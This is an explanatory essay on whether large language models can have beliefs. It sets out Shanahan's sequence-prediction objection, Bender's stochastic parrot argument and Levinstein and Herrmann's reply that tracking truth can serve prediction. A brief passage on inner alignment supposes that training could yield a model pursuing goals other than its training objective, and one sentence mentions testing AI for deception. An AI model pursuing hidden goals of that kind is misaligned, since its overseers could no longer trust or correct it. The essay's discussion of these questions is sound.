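# Can large language models have beliefs? The objection from sequence prediction and the reply that truth can be a means

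## What does a language model do, and what is a belief?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Other software picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this step produces answers, essays and computer code. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022, are built around such models.

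People describe AI assistants as they describe one another, saying that an assistant thinks the museum closes at six or wrongly believes that a certain court case exists. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such descriptions can be literally true. The sequence-prediction objection holds that a language model believes nothing because all it does is predict sequences of text. A common reply is that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, so training could produce beliefs even though nobody aimed to produce them. The disagreement matters in practice. As Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, evaluators who test AI systems for deception presume that the systems have beliefs, since deceiving someone is more than saying something false.

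### How a model predicts the next token

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain the process with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". Trout is an American baseball player, and the obvious continuation is "Angels", still his team in 2026 (CBS Sports, *Angels' Mike Trout*, 2026).

Software first cuts the phrase into tokens, the units the model processes and predicts. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. This phrase has five, one for each word. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token and its position. "Mike" might become a list that begins 0.1, 0.3, −0.2. At this stage, the list for "Trout" contains no information about the word before it.

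The lists then pass through a stack of layers. LLaMA 30b, the model from Meta on which Levinstein and Herrmann ran their experiments, has 60 of them. Each layer makes two additions to the list at each position, which *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) writes (leaving out some minor terms) as a plain sum:

new list = old list + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

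The attention part of the layer brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network, then processes each position separately. Information flows only forward through the sentence, so the list for "plays" can contain information from "Mike" and "Trout" but not from "for". Only the list for the final word, "the", can contain information from the whole phrase.

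These changing lists are the model's activations. They are temporary and differ from one text to the next. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The difference matters for belief because a fact might be stored permanently in the weights, or might appear in the activations only when it is relevant to a text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look among the activations for states that are about the world.

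Experiments can test some of what happens between the first layer and the last. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) describes interventions on a model's activations while it completes statements of fact. Activations in the last layers at the last token mattered strongly, as expected, since the prediction is computed from them. So did activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. In the example, the name ends at "Trout", so if the finding carries over, part of the recall of his team happens there, with three tokens left before the gap.

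The model uses the final list at "the" to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Angels" might get 0.8, with the rest spread over thousands of alternatives. The model makes such a prediction at every position, so it also predicts what follows "Mike" and what follows "Mike Trout" in the same phrase.

A user sees one draw from these probabilities. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses the difference between the learned distribution and any particular sample. If "Angels" has probability 0.8 and the software draws in proportion to the probabilities, about one run in five will continue differently even though the model has not changed. A single false sentence is therefore weak evidence about the model's internal state.

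### Log loss

Training starts with weights that predict badly and adjusts them to reduce a penalty. The penalty is usually log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

log loss = −ln(p)

Suppose the next token in the training text is "Angels". A model that gave "Angels" a probability of 0.2 receives a penalty of −ln(0.2), which is 1.61. A model that gave it 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.22. The penalty is zero at a probability of 1 and 4.61 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024), a work on the law of generative AI, explains this kind of score to lawyers as a measure of how surprised the model is by the correct next word.

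After each batch of text, the training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. This method is called gradient descent. One step will not raise the probability the model gives "Angels" from 0.2 to 0.8, but many steps over a large body of text shift the weights in that direction. Because the model uses the same weights for every text, a change that improves its predictions about baseball but worsens those about chemistry will not last.

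A prediction is "correct" here only in the sense that it matches the token in the training text, which is all the penalty checks. If the text had been a short story in which Trout joins the Yankees, log loss would have rewarded a higher probability on "Yankees". Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to the idea that models represent the world, concede that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth. Much of the dispute is about whether training does so indirectly.

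### Objective, mechanism, goal and product

"It only predicts the next token" can describe four different things, and an argument that switches between them can seem stronger than it is.

The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, in this case log loss. It describes the procedure that made the model. In ordinary use after training, nobody computes a loss on the model's output or uses one to update its weights.

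The mechanism is whatever the trained weights do to turn a text into a set of probabilities. Log loss depends only on those probabilities, not on how the model computes them. Goldstein and Levinstein give the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* as an example of training text, in which the model has to put a high probability on the final word, "way". A model could do that by storing famous sentences, but they would be little help with a newly written sentence about Trout, where the model needs something that connects the player with his team. Both mechanisms lower the loss, and we can find out which one the model uses in a given case only by studying the trained model.

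A goal of the trained system would be an outcome that it adjusts its behavior to bring about. Training lowered the model's log loss, but this does not show that the model has low log loss as a goal. It might have no goals, or goals that nobody chose.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan calls it the "bare-bones" model. Developers usually then post-train it, which means training the same weights further to turn the model into an assistant. The assistant may be one part of a larger product with search, stored files and tools for acting on other programs. Lin's example of a misconception is inferring what such a system can do from the base model's training objective. One can distinguish the system from the base model without accepting that machines have beliefs. Lin, for example, also holds that language models have no unified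 beliefs or intentions.

Where a belief would have to be can depend on which product is under discussion. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, systems that combine a model with written records of observations and plans. In one experiment, the agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville, and the software fed each agent's important memories back into the model to plan the agent's next day. Their best candidate for a belief is a sentence in the agent's memory file, which is outside the model. For a model on its own, the candidates Smolin and Wilder list are the base model, a single running instance with its particular text so far, and the persona that the model takes on in a conversation.

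### What a belief is

Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. This example, from *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025), illustrates most of what philosophers mean by "belief". A belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. It need not be serious or even on the person's mind, and together with a desire it explains what someone does. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for Sydney to have a belief.

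Representationalists say that a person who believes there is beer in the fridge must have something in her head that represents this. She must also be able to recall it, draw conclusions from it and use it to decide what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view.

Dispositionalists say the belief is a pattern in what Sydney does and would do. She goes to the fridge if she is thirsty, says "yes" if a guest asks for beer, and shows surprise if the shelf is empty. The pattern also depends on her desires. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

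Interpretationists explain belief from the standpoint of a person trying to make sense of someone else's behaviour. Daniel Dennett, the best known of them, described three ways of predicting behaviour. We can predict the arc of a diver from physical law and a jogger's pulse on a hill from function. The third way, which he called the intentional stance, is to ascribe beliefs and desires and expect rational action. On his account, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance captures its behaviour well when the other two make prediction difficult. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer could qualify.

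The accounts agree about Sydney but differ on stranger cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Rudolfo, an alien who comes to Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. A dispositionalist can say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points without knowing what is inside him. A representationalist will want to know whether anything inside him represents that fact and guides what he says.

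Language models raise the same difficulty, with less behaviour to interpret. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that someone who keeps investing in the S&P 500 shows a belief that it will rise without ever stating it, whereas a language model only produces tokens. For a representationalist, this is a reason to examine the model's activations. For the other two schools, it matters which product is being assessed, because a system with tools does more that an observer could interpret. If Stalnaker is right that belief and desire require each other, it is hard to attribute beliefs to a system with no goals, however much information it holds.

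Many philosophers combine these views under functionalism, which defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects. A few, called eliminativists, deny that anyone has beliefs, so on their view people lack them just as language models do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is right that there is no universally accepted theory of belief, so anyone who judges whether language models have beliefs has to say which account they are using.

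### Credence, knowledge and consciousness

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. If Sydney thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 0.75, and on the standard treatment she should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the restaurant is open. High credence and belief may be different attitudes. Someone with a ticket in a large, fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still consider it an open question whether it will.

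A language model's credences cannot be read directly from its output. A probability of 0.8 on the token "Angels" is the probability that this token comes next in the text. The sentence could also continue with "Los Angeles Angels" or "same team as last year", so even a model with every indication that Trout plays for the Angels would still have to divide its probability among the different continuations. If a model has a credence that Trout plays for the Angels, it is some other quantity, and finding it takes more work.

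Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, the belief must also be true and justified, and most later analyses modify this one but still require belief. If the Angels traded Mike Trout tomorrow, a model trained on older text might still believe that he plays for them, assuming it has beliefs at all, but that belief would be false and so would not be knowledge. People often have false beliefs, so an assistant's factual errors do not by themselves show that it lacks beliefs.

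The sequence-prediction objection and the replies to it concern belief, not consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that most theories of belief do not require that having a belief feel like anything. They add that if an advanced alien species made contact, people could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's theory is an exception. He counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise at the empty shelf, as part of believing, and he considers a system that behaves and reasons like a believer but feels nothing a borderline case of believing.

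## What is the argument that a sequence predictor cannot believe anything?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a bare-bones model has no real knowledge because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". People already say that a watch does not realise the clocks have changed, which does no harm because nobody takes it literally. Writing weeks after ChatGPT's release, mainly for people who build AI systems, Shanahan worried that chatbots had become so convincing that people would take the same shorthand literally when talking about them. He asked his readers to keep in mind what the underlying model does.

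### Three prompts

Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a language model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of publicly available English text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions.

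His second prompt is "Twinkle twinkle", which a model will continue with "little star". His third is "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which a model will likely continue with "the Shire", Frodo's home in Tolkien's novels.

To a human reader, each of these answers relates to truth differently. Armstrong was a real man, and what happened on the Moon makes the first answer true. Frodo's return is a fact about an imaginary world. "Little star" states nothing, and the only relevant fact is that the words occur in the rhyme. The model performs the same operation each time, and a description of that operation doesn't include these differences. The user has to supply them, for instance by not treating Frodo as a real person.

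### Bob and BOT

Shanahan then compares two conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong, she asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might now say that both Bob and BOT knew the answer.

Bob understands that a person has asked him something and that his answer will affect what she believes. He means to tell her a fact. He can also check whether a sentence is true by looking for himself, consulting a book, asking someone who knows, thinking the matter through or arguing about it with friends.

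BOT produces its answer differently. Questions followed directly by their answers are not especially common in text, but plays and film scripts contain many exchanges between named speakers. BOT's developers therefore place a hidden passage before Alice's question. It introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and includes a couple of sample questions, such as where Einstein was born, with their answers. The model continues this script, and the likely next line is that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

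Shanahan is willing to allow that the model knows which words tend to follow which, but says it would be a category mistake, an error about what kind of thing one is talking about, to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. Returning to the nursery rhyme, he says that someone can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know that twinkle twinkle little, because those words do not state a fact.

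The test shows that knowing what word comes next differs from knowing a fact, but not that a system with the first kind of knowledge must lack the second. Bob has both, since he can finish the rhyme and knows some geography. Shanahan needs further reasons to deny that a model could have both.

### The stochastic parrot

One part of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses an account of communication to explain why machine-written text seems to make sense. One of its examples is a passage that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, produced from a prompt about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. The passage includes a fluent, paragraph-long career history of the group's leader.

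They argue that readers of any text build a partial picture of what the writer believes, wants to convey, and expects the reader to know already. People do this even with a stranger's words, and they also do it with a model's output, although it has no writer. On this view, readers supply the coherence they find in that output.

Bender and colleagues argue that a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. They call it a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because it strings together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. A language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms, which are the written marks themselves. Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier illustrated this with an octopus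 that learns to imitate messages passing through an undersea cable.

The passage does not mention whether models have beliefs, so applying it to belief takes an extra step. Perez Leon's *Do Language Models Communicate?* restates it as two conditions on communication: an intention to communicate and a basis in the real world or in a model of it. The first condition matters less here, because a creature could have beliefs that it never tries to share. The second matters a great deal, because if nothing in a language model represents how things are, a representationalist has nothing to identify as a belief.

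Bender and colleagues give a weaker argument for this second claim. They say that the text cannot rest on any of the three because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and because the machine has no ability to do so. That is a reason to doubt that the model intends to communicate, but little reason to think it has no internal structure that represents the world, since such structure might help it predict text whether or not anyone is listening. They also cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and found that some systems had relied on them, but those systems were much weaker than current ones.

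According to Shanahan, an LLM models an "unimaginably complex" distribution of text. He rejects the idea that it only pastes together fragments of its training text, because then it could not solve reasoning problems it had never seen, and language models sometimes do.

### The argument in steps

Put together from Shanahan's text, with some gaps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. A bare-bones language model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It does nothing else.
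2. Success at this task depends on which words people write, whether or not what they write is true.
3. Any mechanisms that training produces inside the model serve this task, so they cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.
4. The model also has no access to an outside reality against which it could check a sentence, and no way to settle the matter with other speakers.
5. A system has beliefs only if it can distinguish truth from falsehood and revise what it holds in the light of evidence from the world.
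6. Therefore a bare-bones model has no beliefs.

Shanahan extends the conclusion to simple chatbots such as BOT. He sees no category mistake in asking whether a whole system has beliefs. But he still answers no, because software that manages the turns of a conversation gives the system no new way to check anything.

The argument contains three separate reasons for denying that a language model has beliefs, some much stronger than others: (a) the model's objective is prediction, (b) its mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, and (c) it has no access to a reality it could check its words against.

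### (a) The objective is prediction

The shortest form of the objection uses only the first two steps. On this version, the model believes nothing because developers optimised it to predict text and not to believe anything.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because the objective of predicting sequences does not determine which mechanism the model uses to predict them. Levinstein and Herrmann raise this objection, arguing that tracking the truth might be one way to predict well. Shanahan himself writes, near the end of his paper, that the nature of the finished model matters more than the process that produced it.

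The point about prediction is still a useful warning that a correct answer to a familiar question is weak evidence of belief. People write "Neil Armstrong" after that sentence far more often than any other name, so a system that had learned only this regularity would give the same correct answer as a system with a belief about the Moon landing.

### (b) The mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth

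Shanahan anticipates the obvious reply. Neural networks can approximate any computable function as closely as one likes, so with enough data and computing power, gradient descent might discover mechanisms that deserve names such as "knowledge" and "belief", if these are the best way to predict text. He answers that a bare-bones model does not make judgements, and that its internal mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth".

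We can read this in two ways. The modest reading is that the mechanisms follow the truth only as far as the training text does. Suppose nearly every book said that Uganda lies to the south of Rwanda (it lies to the north). A model trained on those books would give "Uganda" a high probability as the name of the country south of Rwanda, and nothing in its training would correct it. This reading is correct, but a schoolgirl who learned geography from the same books would give the same answer, and we would say that she had a false belief. So being misled by text cannot disqualify the model from having beliefs. If there is a relevant difference between the girl and the model, it may be that she could later go and check where Uganda is.

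On a stronger reading, the argument is that nothing inside a language model varies with whether a sentence is true. This is an empirical claim about trained models, and Shanahan offers no experiment to support it. He also says in the same paper that there is no theory yet of how these models work, which makes "cannot believe anything" a strong claim.

He is more open to the idea that models can reason. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. Because logic does not depend on subject matter, he says, a model's lack of contact with the world does not count against its ability to reason. Someone who reverse-engineered a model and found a mechanism that was faithful to logic would have grounds to trust its arguments fully. He makes no similar allowance for belief, presumably because whether a sentence is true usually depends on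 something outside the model, which can't be checked by inspecting the mechanism alone. If so, his case against truth-sensitive mechanisms depends on his claim that models lack access to the world.

### (c) There is no reality to check against

Shanahan calls the lack of access to an external reality the real issue. A natural objection is that Bob probably learned about Burundi from a book or an atlas, and so has no more direct contact with central Africa than BOT has. Shanahan answers that he is asking what a system needs in order to have any beliefs at all, rather than about any particular belief. He thinks it must be able to update its beliefs appropriately in response to evidence from the shared world. Bob can do this, so even something he learned entirely from print can count as a belief.

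*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan's note on how readers had understood the original paper, gives an example. Suppose someone wants to know whether a pot across the room is full of water. A person can walk over, look inside and report back, but a simple chatbot cannot. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this, where people find something out and change what they do and say.

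Shanahan also compares a language model to an encyclopedia. Wikipedia contains the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but if Alice said that Wikipedia "knew" it, she would be using a figure of speech. Shanahan grants that a language model may contain knowledge of the everyday world that no encyclopedia captures, but he denies that containing knowledge amounts to knowing. The comparison fits stored weights, which do nothing until other software runs them, better than it fits a working chatbot, which, unlike an encyclopedia, can combine pieces of information to answer a question nobody has asked before.

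Bender and colleagues propose a related test for communicative intent, which is whether the system or the organisation that deploys it is accountable for the truth of the system's output. This would be too easy to pass as a test of belief, because a publisher can be accountable for errors in an almanac even though the almanac has no beliefs.

Of the three reasons, the lack of access is the hardest to answer by looking inside a model. If a researcher found an internal state that varied closely with the truth, Shanahan could reply that the model still had no way to test it. But this reason has two weak points. First, according to the fifth step, belief requires a capacity to respond to evidence from the world, and not every account of belief in the previous section includes that condition. For a representationalist, it might be enough that an internal state represents Burundi's position and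 guides what the system does. Second, the fourth step, on access, is true of only some products.

### Shanahan's qualifications

Shanahan says in the original paper that he is not arguing that a system based on a language model could never, in principle, have beliefs, and that he does not advocate any particular account of belief. When he asks whether a system "really" believes something, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word once we understood how the system works. He does not assume that some deep metaphysical fact settles the question.

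The 2024 note makes this more explicit. Readers had taken him to hold that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He rejected that position and regretted writing sentences that encouraged that reading. In the spirit of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he prefers to ask how we use words rather than what things are. He explains that his statement that language models do not literally have beliefs is shorthand for the claim that "belief" is not always the right word for what lies behind a model's statement, even where it would be right for a person who said the same thing.

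On this interpretation, much of the objection becomes advice about language, and that advice could change as the systems or our habits of speech change. The sentence about internal mechanisms is harder to read this way, because whether a mechanism is sensitive to truth seems to be a question about the mechanism itself.

Shanahan also arranges systems in a hierarchy. The bare-bones model, which he calls completely passive, is at the bottom, and the simple chatbot is just above it. The higher levels are, in order, models that accept images as well as text, models that can retrieve web pages or run code, and systems that control a robot or a character in a three-dimensional game. The word "belief" requires less caution at each level. The 2024 version of *Talking about Large Language Models*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, goes further than the first draft by granting that a dialogue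 system able to consult outside sources has "a form of access to an external reality", which makes talk of its beliefs a little less misleading.

### Later positions

In *Large Language Models*, an undated overview of his work, Shanahan suggests another way of talking about chatbots, which is to describe them as playing the role of a human character, or of many characters at once. He adds that the obstacle to belief is not an inherent limitation of the technology. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, his 2024 paper with Beth Singler, describes contemporary models as surely more than "stochastic parrots", Bender's label.

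Storrs-Fox's *'How To Think About Large Language Models' with Professor Murray Shanahan* reports on a discussion of the role-play proposal at an Oxford colloquium in October 2024. Shanahan gave two reasons for hesitating to say that chatbots believe things. The first was the familiar point that they do not take part in our world as people do, and the second was that they are less stable than human believers in what they affirm. The second is a different kind of reason because an experimenter can test how consistently a chatbot answers.

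Two commentators replied. The philosopher Anita Avramides asked him to specify what kind of participation is missing, because otherwise nobody can judge whether a future system would have it. The computer scientist Rahul Santhanam doubted that role play avoids the problem, because playing a role may itself require beliefs and intentions. If so, a reason not to ascribe beliefs to a chatbot is also a reason not to say that it plays roles. He also asked how to distinguish playing at something from actually doing it, given that chess computers do seem to play chess.

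By May 2026 Shanahan appears to have moved further. ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026) is a rough translation of a lecture he gave at University College London, and it is too garbled in places for its exact wording to be reliable. In the lecture he says he is now less resistant to saying that language models have beliefs and sees less need to qualify the statement. He also discusses research on how a model adds 36 and 59, partly by estimating the total and partly by working out the last digit. Finding a working method inside the model, even an odd one, makes him more willing to say that it understands addition. This is in tension with his 2022 remark that internal mechanisms could not matter for truth, although addition, like logic, does not require observing the world.

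Bender's position changed less. In slides for a September 2023 talk, Bender (2023) again used the difference between form and meaning to explain why language models do not "understand". She suggested "corpus model" as a better name for them, since they model a particular collection of text.

### Who defends the objection now

Some recent writers take up parts of the argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, adopts the role-play description to distinguish linguistic performance from a subject with an inner life. It leaves open whether artificial minds are possible. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Henry Farrell defends a view he shares with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, that language models are cultural and social technologies, not intelligent, autonomous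 agents. On this view, the models are more like Shanahan's encyclopedia than like Bob.

Others make related claims about thought, understanding or consciousness. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputes a commentary in *Nature* that credits language models with general intelligence. The essay *Don't dethrone consciousness!* quotes Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which he writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" because they lack the affective, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. Someone could accept this and still think a language model has beliefs in the thinner sense that concerns Shanahan.

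Some researchers still object to the word "belief." In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) recounts a talk about how language models make medical decisions. As soon as the speaker mentioned the models' "reported beliefs," an audience member demanded to know why he had to use that word, since it was not clear that language models have beliefs as people do. The speaker replied that he needed the beliefs to work out what the models were trying to achieve, and that it is also unclear what people's beliefs are or whether they are consistent.

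## Does a training objective settle whether a system has beliefs?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the sequence-prediction objections of Shanahan and of Bender and her colleagues "rest on a mistake". They accept that a language model predicts text, but deny that its internal mechanisms must therefore be insensitive to truth. Being able to tell true statements from false ones might be very useful for predicting the next token, and if so, training could produce that ability.

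The reply first appeared in their 2023 preprint. In the version that *Philosophical Studies* printed in July 2025, they moved it ahead of their experiments and thanked Shanahan and others for their comments.

### An investor who cares only about profit

Their main support comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. Its standard model is an agent who maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how strongly the agent cares about an outcome. The agent combines her utilities with her beliefs, which the theory represents as probabilities:

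expected utility of an act = sum, over all possible situations, of (probability of the situation × utility of the act in that situation)

In one sense such an agent cares only about utility, and she values beliefs only because she needs them to choose well. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor who cares only about her returns. They say it would be a mistake to conclude that she has no beliefs just because she is only maximising profit.

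Suppose an investor is considering a share that will gain $30 if a company wins a contract and lose $10 if it does not. If she thinks the probability of a win is 0.4, her expected gain from buying is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10, or $6, so she buys. If she thinks the probability is 0.2, she expects to lose $2, so she doesn't buy. She wants profit equally in both cases, so that desire alone doesn't determine whether she buys.

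Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that accurate beliefs are always useful. They cite work on evolution in which organisms gain by misjudging what is at stake, or get no benefit from having beliefs. They therefore conclude only that it is a "very live hypothesis" that language models have beliefs, and that whether it is correct is largely an empirical matter.

### The form of the mistake

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the mistake as inferring how a system achieves its goal from what that goal is.

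1. Training optimised the system to predict text.
2. Tracking the truth is not the same thing as predicting text.
3. Therefore the system does not track the truth.

Both premises are true of a bare-bones model, but the conclusion does not follow, because tracking the truth might be part of how the system predicts text. The same reasoning fails for the investor, because she forms a view about a contract even though making a profit is not the same as forming one. This error could be called the goal-versus-means fallacy, though the two philosophers call it only a "philosophical mistake".

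The opposite inference, that a model tracks the truth because doing so would help it predict text, is just as bad. Knowing tomorrow's share prices would help an investor more than anything else, but she does not know them. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this error, saying they are entirely open to the possibility that language models have no internal states that qualify as beliefs.

A critic could repair the original argument by adding a premise, for instance that tracking the truth would not improve predictions, or that some simpler mechanism would improve them just as much. The argument would then give a good reason to doubt that training produces truth-tracking. But the new premise is a claim about texts and training methods, and it needs its own evidence.

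*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) identifies a related fallacy in claims that language models cannot be good models of some cognitive capacity because they merely perform statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token prediction. These claims start from what the model does, not from what its developers trained it for. They fail for a similar reason, since a true description of a system at one level does not exclude another at a higher level.

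### A table of word pairs

One of the simplest language models is a table of word pairs. To make one, a programmer counts how often each word in a body of text directly follows every other word, then turns the counts into proportions. If "the" occurs 1,000 times and "Angels" follows it twice, the table gives "Angels" a probability of 0.002 after "the".

These proportions also minimise log loss on that text for any predictor that sees only the previous word. Suppose that, after some word, the text continues with "Angels" three times out of four and with "Yankees" once. A predictor that gives "Angels" a probability of 0.75 and "Yankees" 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56. The loss rises to 0.69 if the probability of "Angels" is lowered to 0.5, and to 0.65 if it is raised to 0.9.

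A word-pair table and a large transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can have the same training objective and training text. Given "Mike Trout plays for the", the table can use only the word "the". It gives "Angels" a probability of 0.002, for a log loss of 6.21, and would give it the same probability after "The sun went down behind the". A transformer that gave "Angels" 0.8 would have a loss of 0.22. Hardly anyone would say that the table believes something about Trout, since nothing in it connects him with his team. Training on log loss is therefore not enough for belief.

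The objective of predicting the next word does not rule out belief either. Imagine that someone pays a baseball fan to guess the next word in newspaper articles, and pays her more the lower her log loss. She practises for months, using her beliefs about Mike Trout whenever they help. Her case shows that a believer can have this objective. But she had beliefs before she started, so it does not show that the objective could produce beliefs in a system that had none. Showing that would require an argument about how training works.

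The table also helps to answer a subtler version of the objection. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critical study of arguments against attributing minds to language models, describes arguments from superfluity, on which successful next-token prediction fully explains a model's outputs, so there is no need to mention beliefs. This reasoning avoids the fallacy above because its conclusion is only that we have no reason to attribute beliefs, not that training excludes them.

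But the table and the transformer have the same objective, so the objective cannot explain why one gives "Angels" a probability of 0.002 and the other 0.8. To explain that, we have to describe how each of them works. The best description of the transformer may or may not mention beliefs, but we still need one even though developers trained the transformer to predict text.

### The investor has a goal

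The investor is a weaker analogy for a language model, because she already wanted money and had beliefs about companies before anyone offered her a share. Training produces a language model by lowering a loss, and the model may not want anything. Levinstein and Herrmann nevertheless write that a model may be "doing its best to track truths about the world" in order to predict accurately, which sounds like they are describing an agent with a goal. In decision theory, beliefs matter because they combine with utilities to determine a choice. If a model has no utilities, the theory gives no reason to expect it to have beliefs.

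They say in a footnote to that sentence that they are ignoring "nuances involving inner alignment", and the footnote remains in the published version. They take the term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Inner alignment is the problem of whether a trained system that pursues goals of its own has goals that match the objective its developers used in training. For example, a bank might reward a trader for profit, while she comes to care mostly about beating a colleague. Similarly, training for accurate prediction might produce a system that pursues something else, which merely went together with accurate prediction during training.

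A mismatch of this kind would barely weaken the reply, because the trader who wants to beat her colleague still needs accurate beliefs about contracts, as she would for many other goals. A model with no goals is a harder case, and setting inner alignment aside does not address it.

Herrmann and Levinstein are more careful on this point in their 2024 paper. They describe the mistake as an inference from "the goal of a system", but correct this in a footnote to what its training objective was. They also say it is not clear that language models have preferences. Bets can reveal a person's credences, but they note that a language model can't collect the winnings, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it had a bank account.

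If so, the investor is still a counterexample, because one case is enough to show that an inference is invalid. But her case is much less useful as a reason to expect a language model to have beliefs.

The published version also mentions accuracy-first epistemology, which treats forming beliefs as an attempt to be accurate for its own sake rather than for a further goal such as profit. This seems closer to what a predictor does. But log loss measures accuracy about the next token, and the question is whether predicting tokens accurately leads to accuracy about the world.

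### What training selects

The reply does not require the model to want accurate predictions or anything else. Training will tend to build and keep a mechanism that responds to whether claims are true if that mechanism would lower the loss on enough texts and gradient descent can reach it by small adjustments. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to natural selection, which favoured reproduction and produced creatures that track the truth as a by-product.

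Goldstein and Levinstein reply, roughly, that developing some internal understanding of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Training a model to predict the next word would then select for the ability to track features of the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which the content of a mental state depends on its function, and its function depends on why evolution selected it. For example, toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. On these theories, the states represent such objects because having them helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training similarly gives a model's weights functions by keeping the weights that reduce prediction error. They acknowledge an important difference, that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower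 loss, but they do not think it matters for these theories.

I find nothing in this version that depends on the investor, but it also supports a weaker conclusion than she seemed to.

Selection could produce internal states that track truth, meaning that they vary with whether a claim is true and influence the output. Whether such states are beliefs depends on the account of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann say in a note to the published version that if the tracking guides action, it makes sense to call it belief. A bare-bones model's only actions are its predictions, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept these as enough. They look for a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to compute its output.

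Someone who agrees with Stalnaker that belief and desire require each other would want more than evidence that a language model represents the world. Goldstein and Levinstein also want more. They think the evidence for such representations is strong, but they leave open whether language models act consistently enough towards goals to have beliefs and desires.

### Other replies to the stochastic parrot argument

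Goldstein and Levinstein make three further replies to the claim that a system trained only to predict words cannot represent the world. One is that the argument proves too much. Human thinking also involves much pattern recognition and statistical learning, and people often accept that computer vision systems trained on patterns represent features of the world. This is a good answer to anyone whose objection rests on training alone, but Shanahan can respond that people, unlike a bare-bones model, can check the patterns they have learned.

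Another reply is that models can have abilities that were not an explicit part of the training objective. GPT-3, for instance, could perform new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt. A user who wants to know Marie Curie's nationality can first supply Einstein's and Gandhi's, and models often answer better after such examples. This shows that a trained system can do things its objective does not specify. It is weaker evidence of belief, since we would also expect a good text predictor to continue a pattern in its prompt.

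Their remaining reply relies on experiments that found structured representations inside models. Unlike the other two replies, it bears directly on whether a model's mechanisms are sensitive to truth.

### What is left of the objection

The means reply defeats strand (a), the argument that a model has no beliefs because its objective is prediction, which Shanahan has also rejected.

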